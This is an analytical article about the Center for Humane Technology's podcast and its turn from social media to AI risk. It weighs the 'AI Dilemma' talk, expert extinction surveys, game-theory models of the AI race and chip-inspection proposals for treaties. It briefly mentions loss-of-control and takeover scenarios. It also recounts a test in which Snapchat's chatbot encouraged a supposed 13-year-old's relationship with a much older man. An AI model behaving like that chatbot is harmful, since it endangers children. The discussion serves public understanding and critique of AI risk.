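# Your Undivided Attention: the Center for Humane Technology's podcast and its coverage of AI risk

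## What is Your Undivided Attention, and how did it move from social media to AI?

*Your Undivided Attention* is an interview podcast about what technology does to the people who use it. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a small nonprofit in San Francisco, has published it since 2019, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin host it. The show dealt mostly with social media until early 2023, when it turned mostly to artificial intelligence.

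Harris was a design ethicist at Google. In 2013 he wrote a presentation there asking the company to respect its users' attention. It went viral, and he left at the end of 2015 to campaign on the subject. Raskin, a designer, invented infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts so that a page never ends. He also co-founded the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to decode animal communication. The two set up CHT in 2018 with Randima Fernando. CHT also briefs lawmakers and trains product designers, so its podcast is made by advocates who want particular laws and products to change.

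CHT released a trailer on 16 April 2019 and the first episode on 10 June. New episodes come out every other Thursday, and most last between 37 and 51 minutes. Usually one or two of the hosts interview an academic, a journalist or someone who has left a technology company. The podcast also includes a yearly round of listeners' questions, feed drops (episodes republished from other podcasts), and "Spotlight" episodes, in which the hosts often talk without a guest. Josh Lash and Julia Scott produce the show, according to CHT's *Your Undivided Attention* page of November 2026. The show belongs to TED's podcast network, as CHT announced in *TED Audio Collective Adds Your Undivided Attention*.

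The producers print corrections under many episodes, including corrections to what their own hosts said. After an episode in February 2026, they noted that Harris's figure of about $150 million for a year's funding of AI safety organizations was "not strictly verifiable".

Daniel Barcay was a third host for about two years. He is CHT's executive director and a former Google engineer, according to his staff biography, *Daniel Barcay*. An Apple Podcasts description from around June 2024 lists him as a co-host with Harris and Raskin, and by 18 July he was interviewing guests alongside Harris. CHT's page for the show named only Harris and Raskin in a version from roughly mid-2025, but named all three in a version from early 2026. The feed still credited all three on 14 May 2026, according to a podcast directory. CHT had apparently dropped Barcay's name from the show's page by late June, and by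 mid-August the feed credited only Harris and Raskin.

### The race for attention

The early show's main argument was that technology companies were "locked in an arms race to seize your attention", as the Center for Humane Technology wrote in the original blurb.

Social networks and video sites are free to use because advertisers pay to be seen on them. The longer people stay, the more advertising a company can sell. In this attention economy, free services compete for the same hours of people's time, so a company that makes its product less gripping can expect to lose users to one that doesn't. For example, CHT wrote in the notes to a 2022 episode that when TikTok introduces a more addictive feature, Facebook and Twitter have to copy it to keep up.

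If companies judge designs by how long they hold people's attention, designs that exploit human weaknesses will tend to win. People keep checking their phones because of uncertain rewards, the wish for approval, and the pleasure of being angry at someone. CHT called the result a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". When an engineer raises viewing time and a manager rewards the engineer for it, the side effects can include lonely teenagers or a furious electorate, even if nobody wanted either.

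The first guest, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, had studied slot machines for years. She argued that gamblers are often not after money, and that people who mindlessly open Facebook or Twitter are after the same thing as gamblers. A guest in August 2019 was Gloria Mark, a professor of informatics at the University of California, Irvine, who measures office workers' attention spans. The episode notes in Center for Humane Technology's *Explore every episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention* report that our attention breaks every 40 seconds, and connect the interruptions with stress that follows workers home.

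Mark's work gives good support to part of the argument, suggesting that attention is fragmented and that this is harmful. But neither guest's research shows that the business model is the cause. Many of an office worker's interruptions, such as email from a boss, don't come from advertising-funded products, and casinos don't make their money from advertising.

For that link, the show relied on people who had worked inside the companies. Guillaume Chaslot helped write YouTube's recommendation engine, the software that picks the next video. On 10 July 2019 he explained how a system built to keep people watching, whatever the content, ends up promoting outrage and conspiracy theories. His account carries considerable weight because he knew the system first-hand. But by then he was also running a website that tracks YouTube's recommendations to press the company to change, and one engineer's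 account of how the system works can't establish how large its effects are.

The show traced the problem back further than columnists who make this argument, who tend to treat it as new. In April 2020, the law professor Tim Wu took the hosts through the history of advertising-funded news, from the yellow press to the backlash that produced ethical codes for journalists. That history suggests the race for attention has been slowed before.

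*The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about how social media holds users' attention and steers their behavior, then brought the argument to a much larger audience. It featured Harris, Raskin and Fernando, reached 38 million households in its first month and won two Emmys. Harris's own website, *Tristan Harris*, puts the eventual audience at over 100 million people in 190 countries, though he has an interest in the film's reputation. The film made Harris and Raskin the people journalists and insiders thought of when social media was in the news. When Frances Haugen came forward in 2021 as the source of Facebook's leaked internal research, she gave them her first long interview.

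### From feeds to language models

The show's subjects varied widely between 2021 and early 2023, with no gradual shift towards AI. In the summer and fall of 2021, the Center for Humane Technology published two special episodes on the Facebook leaks, one with a writer on breathing and free diving, and another with a philosopher on life-changing experiences. In spring 2022 the show covered civil war, decentralized weapons and Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Episodes on cyber-war, TikTok and the metaverse followed later that year. On 2 February 2023 the guest was an evolutionary theorist talking about cooperation.

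Two weeks later, on 16 February, Harris and Raskin devoted an episode to large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT less than three months before. The notes to Center for Humane Technology's *Synthetic Humanity* (2023) describe the model behind ChatGPT as, at its core, an "incredibly sophisticated word predictor", good at guessing what comes next but not knowledgeable.

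The hosts worried less about the text chatbots produce than about the relationships people form with them. They argued that people change most through relationships, as when a friend introduces a new idea or someone falls in love and starts to see things differently. A chatbot that knows its user and imitates empathy could have the same kind of influence on millions of people at once. They called these bonds synthetic relationships and expected companies to compete to offer the best ones. They also warned about automated love scams, emails forged in the victim's own writing style, and chatbots that persuade people to vote for a candidate. They saw benefits too, in drug design and materials science.

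This is much like the 2019 argument, except that companies would now compete for attachment instead of attention. The remedies also drew on that earlier argument. Harris and Raskin wanted to keep engagement-maximizing techniques out of chatbots, and they liked Congressman Ted Lieu's proposal for an AI safety agency. Their most original idea was to test how new chatbots affect simulated people over time before releasing them to real ones. That would require simulations that get attached, and get hurt, the way people do. The hosts cited research that used language models to stand in for groups of survey respondents, which is much easier.

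The episode's forecast has held up fairly well. In February 2023, Harris and Raskin were mostly describing what they expected. By 2025 they had cases to discuss, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long use of ChatGPT and whose parents are suing OpenAI. In January 2026 their guest Zak Stein, who had analyzed dozens of cases of people losing touch with reality in conversations with chatbots, spoke of an "attachment economy". Dozens of collected cases can show that a harm is real without showing how common it is. CHT is also directly involved in the issue, as an expert consultant in lawsuits over suicides linked to AI.

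The show released one more TikTok episode before The AI Dilemma, a recorded talk published on 24 March 2023 that set its new direction. The hosts later said that people inside AI companies had come to them, worried about how fast their employers were releasing products. Outsiders can't check this account of private conversations, but it fits how abruptly the show changed.

### "First contact"

Harris and Raskin, both critics of social media, explained their turn to language models by saying they had been talking about AI all along. In July 2023, the Center for Humane Technology introduced an episode on lawsuits against social media companies by calling social media humanity's "first contact" with AI.

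The comparison rests on the fact that social media feeds use machine learning. Software predicts which post or video will hold a particular user, shows it, observes what the user does and adjusts its next prediction. Billions of people were using such feeds well before ChatGPT came out. The software was designed for the narrow goal of increasing time on the site, and it had effects its makers hadn't planned. In the hosts' view, society has already tried releasing a powerful AI system first and thinking about rules afterwards, and it went badly. They therefore treat the lawsuits over social media as lessons for AI law.

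The analogy is right about the technology. Chaslot's 2019 episode on YouTube was about an AI system, even if few listeners would have described it that way. The economic half of the analogy is weaker. A feed selects from things people have made, and it earns more from advertisers the longer users stay. The chatbot companies of 2023 mainly sold subscriptions and access to their models, so it no longer followed automatically that their products had to be addictive to make money. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee and rarely uses the service is still profitable, though they may not renew. The hosts instead relied on a broader claim that companies were racing one another for users and market position, which needs its own evidence.

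### Counting the change

The change of subject is clear in a count of 102 episodes. An episode is classed as mainly about AI if its title or description makes AI systems, their builders or the rules for them the main subject. This excludes social media episodes that only discuss algorithms and episodes on other subjects that draw a lesson for AI, such as the 2025 episode on the ozone treaty. The 102 episodes include bonus episodes, reruns and feed drops, but not the trailer.

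| Year | Part of the year counted | Episodes | Mainly about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | June–December (the whole run) | 11 | 0 |
| 2020 | January–April | 5 | 0 |
| 2021 | July–October | 6 | 0 |
| 2022 | February–April; episodes 54–57 and the specials among them | 12 | 0 |
| 2023 | February–December | 25 | 16 |
| 2024 | January to episode 88 in the spring; July–August | 11 | 8 |
| 2025 | Episodes 114–119, 121 and 122 | 8 | 7 |
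| 2026 | January to 12 November | 24 | 21 |

The share of episodes about AI rises from zero to about two-thirds within 2023, and to seven-eighths by 2026. Some of the classifications are debatable. The 2023 total includes the psychotherapist Esther Perel on "artificial intimacy", which is partly about dating apps, and the 2026 total includes an episode on transhumanism in Silicon Valley. Classifying such cases differently would change a year's total by two or three episodes. The count covers only a minority of the episodes from 2020 to 2022, so it could have missed an occasional one on AI. Taking the "first contact" comparison literally would also mean counting Chaslot's episode, and several around it, as AI episodes.

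The podcast's coverage of AI also broadened. In 2023, many of the AI episodes were about what the technology was and whether governments could regulate it. By 2026, the Center for Humane Technology was releasing episodes on AI and jobs, AI in policing, AI treaties, and a benchmark for how chatbots treat children.

The podcast kept covering social media after it turned to AI. In early 2024 it ran an episode on a Senate hearing with social media executives, and another with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt on teenagers' mental health. On 26 March 2026 Harris and Raskin discussed two trials, in California and New Mexico, in which juries had found Meta and Google liable for addictive, harmful products and for failing to protect children. Raskin had testified about infinite scroll in New Mexico as a fact witness, which meant he described what he had done and seen and didn't give an expert opinion.

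The hosts compared the verdicts to the tobacco cases of the 1990s. They cared less about the damages than about what the courts might order next, because state attorneys general were asking for changes to the products themselves and had found ways around Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The verdicts were the closest the show's original campaign had come to a win. The episode ran for 19 minutes, while a conversation about an AI documentary that CHT had released three days earlier ran for 47.

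## What did the "AI Dilemma" talk claim, and were its claims sound?

The insiders called Harris and Raskin in January 2023, Harris recalled in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026). The two then interviewed what Harris called "the top 100 people in AI". He told the podcaster Sam Harris, in a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, that they turned the interviews into a presentation and took it to New York, Washington and San Francisco. The New York audience included over a hundred leaders from media, government, philanthropy and business, according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023).

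CHT's recording of the talk predates OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the talk. CHT released it as a podcast episode and a YouTube video. TED's technology podcast ran the episode in its own feed on 7 July, with notes in which CHT described the talk as the insiders' concerns turned into "a cohesive story".

### The argument of the talk

Harris began by saying he felt as if Robert Oppenheimer had called him in 1944 to tell him that something called the Manhattan Project was about to change the world, and that its makers were deploying it dangerously, according to the transcript on The Singju Post. Oppenheimer stood for the worried AI insiders. Harris then said that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct because we can't control AI. He asked whether the audience would board a plane if half the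 engineers who made it thought it had a 10% chance of going down.

A few minutes later the hosts explained that this wasn't their subject. Raskin described an "AGI apocalypse", in which an AI becomes smarter than people, improves itself and carries out a wish in a disastrous way. He called it a real concern but put it aside. So the talk's best-known number measures fear of a danger that the rest of the talk is not about.

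The hosts wanted to discuss a new class of system. Image recognition, speech and robotics used to be separate fields with their own textbooks. In 2017 researchers invented the transformer, a design that treats almost any data as a kind of language and learns by predicting the missing pieces. Progress in one field then carried over to the others. Harris and Raskin called the results "Gollem-class AIs", a loose acronym for generative large language multimodal models and a reference to the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life. They said they didn't mean that AI had a mind or goals of its own.

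They showed software that reconstructed what people were looking at from brain scans, located people in a room from Wi-Fi signals, and copied a voice from three seconds of audio. Raskin had pasted code from an email server into GPT and got back a working program to exploit a flaw in the code. He asked the audience to see all of this as "one mega demo". That's fair in the sense that the demonstrations shared methods, but they came from different labs, and a listener could easily think a single system did everything.

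The talk then turned to emergent abilities, which are skills that larger models have and smaller ones lack, though no one specifically trained for them. One example was arithmetic, which models fail at until they reach a certain size. Another was a model that had practised answering questions only in English and then began answering them in Persian. The hosts also said that GPT had gone from the level of a four-year-old in 2020 to almost that of a nine-year-old in November 2022 on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking, and that researchers had noticed this only in the month before the talk.

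Some of this suddenness can come from the scoring. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of a sum right, and its accuracy on each digit rises steadily as it grows, from 50% to 80% to 95%. If the errors are independent, the share of fully correct answers is the fifth power of those figures, so it jumps from 3% to 33% to 77% even though the underlying improvement is steady. The ability is still real, and a company that tested only the smaller model would have missed it. The theory-of-mind ages are more doubtful, because the internet is full of descriptions of these tests and a model may have learned the answers from them.

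The hosts also said that researchers have "no way to know" what else is in the models. That's too strong, because researchers found every one of these abilities by testing. Testing can't prove that an ability is absent, and this weaker claim would have been enough for the argument. Harris also went too far when he said there was "no research" on making models behave in the longer term, but soon afterwards he said that 30 people were building AI for every one working on its safety.

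Raskin then turned to the speed of AI progress. Language models could now write some of their own training data, and one model had made a quarter of the code it worked on 2.5 times faster. In 2021 professional forecasters expected AI to reach 52% on a test of competition mathematics in four years, but it passed 50% in less than one. Raskin said that "nukes don't make stronger nukes", but AI makes stronger AI. In March 2023 that claim about AI was mostly a forecast, and he admitted that nobody had yet fully applied the code-improving model to itself.

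The harms they foresaw included automated hacking, blackmail, scams with cloned voices, propaganda tailored to each recipient, and the competition for users' attachment that they had described in February. Raskin said 2023 was the year when "all content-based verification breaks", and 2024 would be "the last human election", after which the side with more computing power would win. "All" was an exaggeration, though cloned voices did make it riskier to trust a familiar voice on the phone. The election forecast is nearly untestable, because a campaign with more money can usually buy more computing power too.

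The talk's best evidence of harm was a test of Snapchat's new chatbot. Raskin posed as a 13-year-old girl whose new boyfriend was 18 years older and was taking her out of state. The chatbot responded approvingly and suggested candles and music for her first time having sex. This was only one conversation, but children were already using the chatbot.

Harris and Raskin wanted companies to "selectively slow down the public deployment" of large language models, which was less than many of their critics assumed they were asking for. Harris added that this was "not about stopping the research". They wanted developers to have to show that a model is safe before release, as makers of drugs and airplanes must. They also relayed proposals that companies should know who gets access to their models and be liable if a model leaks. Harris compared releasing AI to the public with testing nuclear weapons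 above ground, which countries had agreed to stop. Raskin wanted lab heads and safety experts to hold a televised discussion, like the one that followed *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched.

In response to worries about China, Harris and Raskin argued that Chinese developers were following American ones and learned a lot from American models that were released or leaked. Facebook's model, for example, had leaked within days of its release.

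This remedy suits the Snapchat chatbot and the voice scams. It does much less about the risk of extinction, because a company can lose control of a model it has never released, and several of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 happened during their own tests.

### Half of AI researchers?

The statistic comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In the summer of 2022, the group emailed about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It got 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

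Three of the survey's questions dealt with catastrophe, and people often mix them up. One, given to all respondents, was how likely it was that the long-run effect of AI that outperforms humans at every task would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In response, 48% gave a probability of at least 10%, and a quarter gave zero. The levels of badness in this wording "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, so the group added two questions that mentioned extinction explicitly and assigned them to respondents at random.

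One of these asked for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. The other asked for the probability of the same outcome as a result of human inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 162 people answered this second question, so a median of 10% means that at least 81 of them gave 10% or more. Harris's "half" comes from this result, and his arithmetic is right.

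Critics objected to the small number of responses. The technology journalist Kara Swisher told Harris that the survey had about 150 responses, and The Daily Beast wrote that only 3% of the experts contacted had "answered the question at all". But AI Impacts never showed the question to most of the other respondents. A random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the true share among people willing to take the survey was probably between 42% and 58%.

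The 83% who never replied are a much bigger worry. If none of them would have given 10% or more, the share among everyone contacted would be 9%, and if all of them would have, it would be 91%. Both extremes are very unlikely, but we can't work out where in that range the true share falls from the replies alone.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has some evidence that the bias is small. Grace points out in *FAQ* (2025) that the invitations didn't mention risk and that the team paid people to take part. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else, so the typical answer doesn't depend on enthusiasts. This is good support for the 5% median, but less direct support for the claim that half give 10% or more. Grace also notes that 95% of respondents reached the end in 2023.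 Only 73% finished in 2022, the year Harris was citing, so dropouts could have skewed that result more.

Harris also said "humans go extinct" and left out disempowerment, which the survey question included. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the fraction is low. The question also had no deadline, whereas the passengers in Harris's comparison are about to take off. The survey's medians are inconsistent too. The median probability was 10% for humanity ending through loss of control of AI, but only 5% for AI ending humanity in any way, which includes loss of control. This may be chance, since different people answered the two questions, or it may be because a specific story feels more likely than a general one.

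Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues. They got 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate, and published the results in January 2024.

| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Gave 10% or more, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 559 | 5% | 48% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
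| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 149 | 5% | not published | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | at least 50% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI within 100 years | not asked | – | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The control question produced almost the same result as before with four times as many answers, which largely resolves the complaint about the subsample. The other two problems remain, because the same team recruited people in much the same way and kept the wording. The extinction question with a 100-year limit produced a lower figure than either of the two without a time limit.

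Other surveys have given quite different numbers. Grace and colleagues cite one from 2022 in which 36% of computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. In another, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%.

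Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by the end of October 2025. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts know little about basic AI safety concepts. This weakens the airplane comparison, which works because aircraft engineers know how planes fail. The more recent figures come from individuals. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and that Hubinger, of the AI company Anthropic, puts it above 10% within the next decade. But journalists quote these people partly because they're worried, so their estimates don't show what half the field thinks.

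### Did ChatGPT teach itself chemistry?

On the Sunday after the episode came out, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut tweeted that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry" and that nobody had programmed it to. "It decided to teach itself, then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked," he wrote (Gizmodo, 2023).

The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom* cites an unnamed source "with close knowledge of the situation" who traced Murphy's tweet to a CHT presentation. The transcript of the talk makes this easy to believe. The hosts said that Gollems had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", that ChatGPT was better at it than many systems trained for the purpose, and that over 100 million people could now make nerve gas from things sold at Home Depot. Murphy appears to have added the word "decided" himself.

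Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied to Murphy that "every sentence is incorrect". Mitchell's *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* opens with the exchange. Mitchell told The Daily Beast that ChatGPT doesn't teach itself anything. People train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. It has no intentions, so it doesn't decide anything either.

Mitchell was right about the mechanism, so the hosts' phrase was wrong too. A model that answers chemistry questions after being trained on chemistry papers hasn't silently taught itself the subject. But "every sentence" went too far, because OpenAI had not set out to build a chemistry system, and anyone could access what the model had learned by asking it. The part of the talk's claim that has lasted is that training a model to predict text can give it useful skills that its makers didn't plan and may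 discover only after release. The nerve gas line needed more support than the hosts gave it, because describing a synthesis falls far short of giving 100 million people the ability to carry one out.

Some of the dismissals have held up less well than the claim. The Daily Beast compared ChatGPT to the predictive text on a phone, and said it couldn't teach itself "really anything at all". A note that Twitter users attached to the tweet, which Vice quoted, called ChatGPT "a system of averages". Neither description would lead anyone to expect that by late 2026 language models would be proving mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The models learn by predicting the next token, but that turned out to be a poor guide to what they would be able to do.

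### The critics and the airplane

Steven Levy heard the talk in New York and wrote about it for WIRED in March 2023 under the headline "How to Start an AI Panic". According to The Daily Beast, he compared its tone to *Reefer Madness*, the 1930s scare film about marijuana. But he agreed with the hosts on the main practical point. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes him as writing, "We need to be thoughtful as we roll out AI". He added that it's hard to think clearly about something presented as the apocalypse. I think that's a fair complaint about a talk that raised extinction in its opening minutes and then asked for slower product launches.

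Nirit Weiss-Blatt was much harsher in Techdirt, accusing Harris of running "AI Panic as a Business" and describing the talk as a lecture on how AI could wipe out humanity. Weiss-Blatt ends the article with a list of seven marks of an "AI doomer", including inventing extinction scenarios, saying that AI should be stopped, and ignoring trade-offs, and says Harris meets all seven. He didn't meet those three in this talk. The hosts set the extinction scenario aside, said they weren't against building AI, and returned several times to its benefits, from medical discoveries to Raskin's own work on animal communication. The charge about money is harder to dismiss, because CHT does depend on people thinking its subject is urgent. That is a reason to check CHT's claims, but it doesn't refute them.

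The Daily Beast called Harris a "science populist", someone who spins sensational stories around scientific facts. Besides misreading the survey, its article places the talk a month after the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, but the talk came first. The article also reports an awkward exchange in which Swisher challenged Harris on the extinction figure and he answered, "Don't trust one survey."

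Harris and Raskin repeated the figure in a New York Times essay they wrote with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It came out on 24 March 2023, the same day as the podcast episode, and argued that AI released irresponsibly threatens the "foundations of our society", as Fortune (2023) reported. The essay asks readers to imagine boarding a plane when half of its engineers say there's a 10% chance it will crash and kill everyone on board. Noah Giansiracusa, a professor who writes about the risks of AI, called the analogy "wildly misleading".

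According to The Daily Beast, Harris gave Swisher that answer weeks before the essay came out. The article gets the date of the talk wrong, so it may have this order wrong too. If the order is right, Harris told a journalist not to trust just one survey, then put his name to a comparison based on one. If the interview came later, he was disavowing a statistic he had already used in the New York Times.

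## How does the show explain the race to build AI, and does the explanation hold?

The AI Dilemma's call for slower launches depended on an explanation of why companies wouldn't slow down by themselves. Harris and Raskin condensed that explanation into three rules: inventing a technology creates new responsibilities; if the technology confers power, it starts a race; and if the racers don't coordinate, the race ends in tragedy. The hosts revisited the rules two weeks after the talk came out, in a 22-minute episode, *The Three Rules of Humane Tech* (2023).

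Most of the argument depends on the second rule, which needs a condition. A race is dangerous only if the technology gives power over rivals, as a better missile does, or a model that can break into another country's computers. A vaccine gives a country power over a disease without making its neighbors worse off.

### Blaming incentives

Harris told the interviewer Steven Bartlett in November 2025 that anyone who knows the incentives knows something about the future they lead to, according to The Singju Post. He and Raskin had reasoned this way about social media. The Center for Humane Technology described social media companies as stuck in "multipolar traps", in which each party does something harmful because the others do. For example, a new chief executive at Facebook would still have had to compete with TikTok.

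AI companies compete on how capable their models are. Harris told Ian Bremmer of GZERO Media that a company trying to fix climate change or energy would apply its models to those problems. Instead, AI companies put most of their investment into the next model because they believe a more intelligent one will solve everything else, and so do their competitors.

Explaining behavior by incentives can easily turn into excusing it. In June 2026 Harris said people in the industry reason that nobody can stop AI, so they aren't to blame for speeding it up. He has compared the belief that AI is inevitable to "casting a spell", because AI will only be inevitable if everyone building it thinks so. The show sometimes explains the race by the builders' beliefs instead of their incentives, which would mean that it does matter who they are. In October 2026 it presented a version of transhumanism that treats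 human beings as a defective early draft, and described this as the philosophy behind the AI race.

### A worked example

A small game makes the incentive argument precise. Two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs are made up for illustration, and each cell gives lab A's payoff first.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

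If lab B slows down, lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If lab B races, lab A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Lab A does better by racing either way, and lab B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither lab has to be greedy or reckless to end up in it.

An inspector who takes 2 points from any lab caught racing would change these payoffs. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, racing against a lab that slows down is worth 4 − 2*p* on average, compared with 3 for slowing down. Racing against a lab that races is worth 2 − 2*p*, compared with 1 for slowing down. In both cases, slowing down is better once *p* is above one half. With a penalty of 10 points, slowing down is better once *p* is above 10%. So the checks don't have to be perfect, provided that someone can impose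 the penalty.

Fear can also change the game. Suppose both labs believe that racing alone brings disaster, so its payoff falls from 4 to 0. Each lab then does best to slow down if the other does, because it gets 3 instead of 0. But each still does best to race if the other races, because it gets 2 instead of 1, so two labs that don't trust each other may both keep racing. Harris described a similar shift in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), where he said the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" outweighs the fear of losing to a rival. Both sides have to feel that fear, though. If lab B still expects 4 from racing alone, it will race, and lab A then does better to race as well.

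The probability of disaster matters too. If slowing down is worth 3, and racing alone is worth 0 in a disaster and 4 otherwise, a lab should slow down only if it puts the chance of disaster above 25%. The AI Impacts surveys found medians of 5% to 10% for extinction or something similarly bad, which is too low to justify slowing down. If a disaster counts as −20 instead of 0, the threshold drops to about 4%, which is below those medians.

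In the episode *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?*, Harris went further and gave the outcome a value of negative infinity, which makes cooperation rational for anyone who sees it clearly. But even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, so by the same reasoning people should give up a great many technologies.

### Is game theory the problem?

Harris made that remark in an episode of 8 January 2026 with S. M. Amadae, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki who objects to reasoning this way at all. The Center for Humane Technology's *The World That Game Theory Built* sets out her case. She argues game theory is an invention that people mistake for a law of nature. It treats everything of value as scarce, although friendship and love don't run out when people share them. It also assumes people naturally compete, yet when she teaches the prisoner's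 dilemma in Finland, her students cooperate.

The Center for Humane Technology's episode notes overstate the point when they say game theory holds that cooperation is irrational. A reader replied under the Center's article that game theory measures what people gain by cooperating and explains why they may fail to. The version of the game with a disaster in it shows that the reader is right. Amadae's solution is to ask yourself whether you would cooperate if the other side already had, and a lab that answers yes has changed its payoffs in the same way the disaster does. Her students' behavior shows that people care about more than points, but it is little evidence of how companies would act when they have investors and rivals they can't observe.

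A better objection to the simple game is that it has only one round. Suppose the labs play repeatedly, and each stops cooperating for good once the other has raced. With the original payoffs, slowing down is then the better choice as long as there's a better than even chance of another round. A lab that expects the first winner to take everything has little reason to care about later rounds, so this expectation makes the race worse.

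### What about China?

The Center for Humane Technology's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023) disputes five beliefs that the hosts thought were hindering action. One is that the US can't pause because it has to stay ahead of China. The hosts answered that countries should compete to use AI safely, and that the West's haste was helping China catch up. Competing on safety would be better, but the first answer doesn't explain why China would agree to it. The second answer, which they had already given in the talk, is stronger because it means the leader gains less from racing than it expects.

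Later in 2023 the hosts discussed the question with Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology policy, and the journalist Karen Hao. Harris discussed it again with the China experts Selina Xu and Matt Sheehan in *America and China Are Racing to Different AI Futures*. According to GZERO Media (2025), Harris thinks American companies are pursuing general intelligence, "god in a box", while China is putting AI into factories and medicine. If so, the symmetrical game is a poor model of the two countries, and the US would lose less by slowing down than it fears. But a country can deploy AI now and still pursue general intelligence later.

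American fear of China also has a history. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, policy circles in Washington took up the ideas after ChatGPT came out that general AI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would dominate for good. As the headline suggests, the industry helped spread these ideas. This complicates the hosts' theory that companies are mainly caught in the race, since some of them also promoted it.

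An article in Lawfare argues that AI, unlike the space race, has no finish line. It accepts that an American lead is useful at the margin, but argues that AI's costs and benefits should still be weighed like those of every other technology. If that's right, there will always be another round, and restraint is easier to sustain than the simple game implies.

### Checking on a rival

The inspector in the worked example must be able to see what the labs are doing. In *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, from June 2026, Harris asked two policy researchers, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, how that could work.

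They would start with chips. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, but frontier AI needs a huge number of physical chips, and very few companies supply them. Fist said that Nvidia designs about 90% of the world's AI chips, that TSMC manufactures about 90% of those, and that big American cloud companies use about 70%.

An inspector would first need to know where the chips are. A server can send a chip a signal and time the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, the delay gives the maximum distance to the chip. Fist would add random inspections. He estimated that with about 20 million AI chips in the world, 10,000 inspections a year would give 90% confidence that all of them are where they should be. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency does about 3,000 a year.

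Random sampling can't verify every chip. But if each visit checks one chip at random, 10,000 visits have a 90% chance of exposing a diversion of about 4,600 chips, far fewer than leading labs use to train their models. The bigger problem is chips that inspectors don't know about, and Egan thinks there are probably many of them already.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Many chips have a secure area that can sign a record of what ran on them, and a lab could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, which would commit the lab to those logs without revealing them. Early research suggests signals such as energy use can show whether a data center is training a model or only running one. For now, the signed records depend on the lab's cooperation, and Egan said protection against tampering by a determined adversary is well over a year away.

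Fist said that a new chip design would take at least two years to account for most of the world's computing power, while many people at the labs expect that within 18 months AI will be able to build its own successor. He would therefore begin with existing chips and human inspectors. By his count, fewer than 50 people are working on the engineering.

Fist and Egan draw encouragement from nuclear treaties. In the 1980s the US and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles that could reach their targets in under ten minutes. An X-ray scanner made the ban possible by measuring the width of missiles leaving Soviet factories without exposing the rest of the design. The monitoring network for nuclear tests has detected all six North Korean tests, though experts once doubted that seismometers could distinguish an underground test from an earthquake.

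North Korea kept testing anyway. In the worked example's terms, detection was close to certain and the penalty was too small. Fist and Egan have a plausible plan for detection, but it's much less clear who could impose a penalty on the US or China.

### Reykjavik

Harris said in the June episode that talks between the US and China on AI would have sounded crazy three months earlier. He attributed the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability worried both governments. Fist agreed, adding that neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have such a model. President Trump had said after a summit with Xi Jinping that cooperation on safeguards was possible. This is fairly good evidence for the hosts' claim that a shared danger can change the incentives in the race, though agreeing to keep a dangerous model from criminals is easier than agreeing not to build it.

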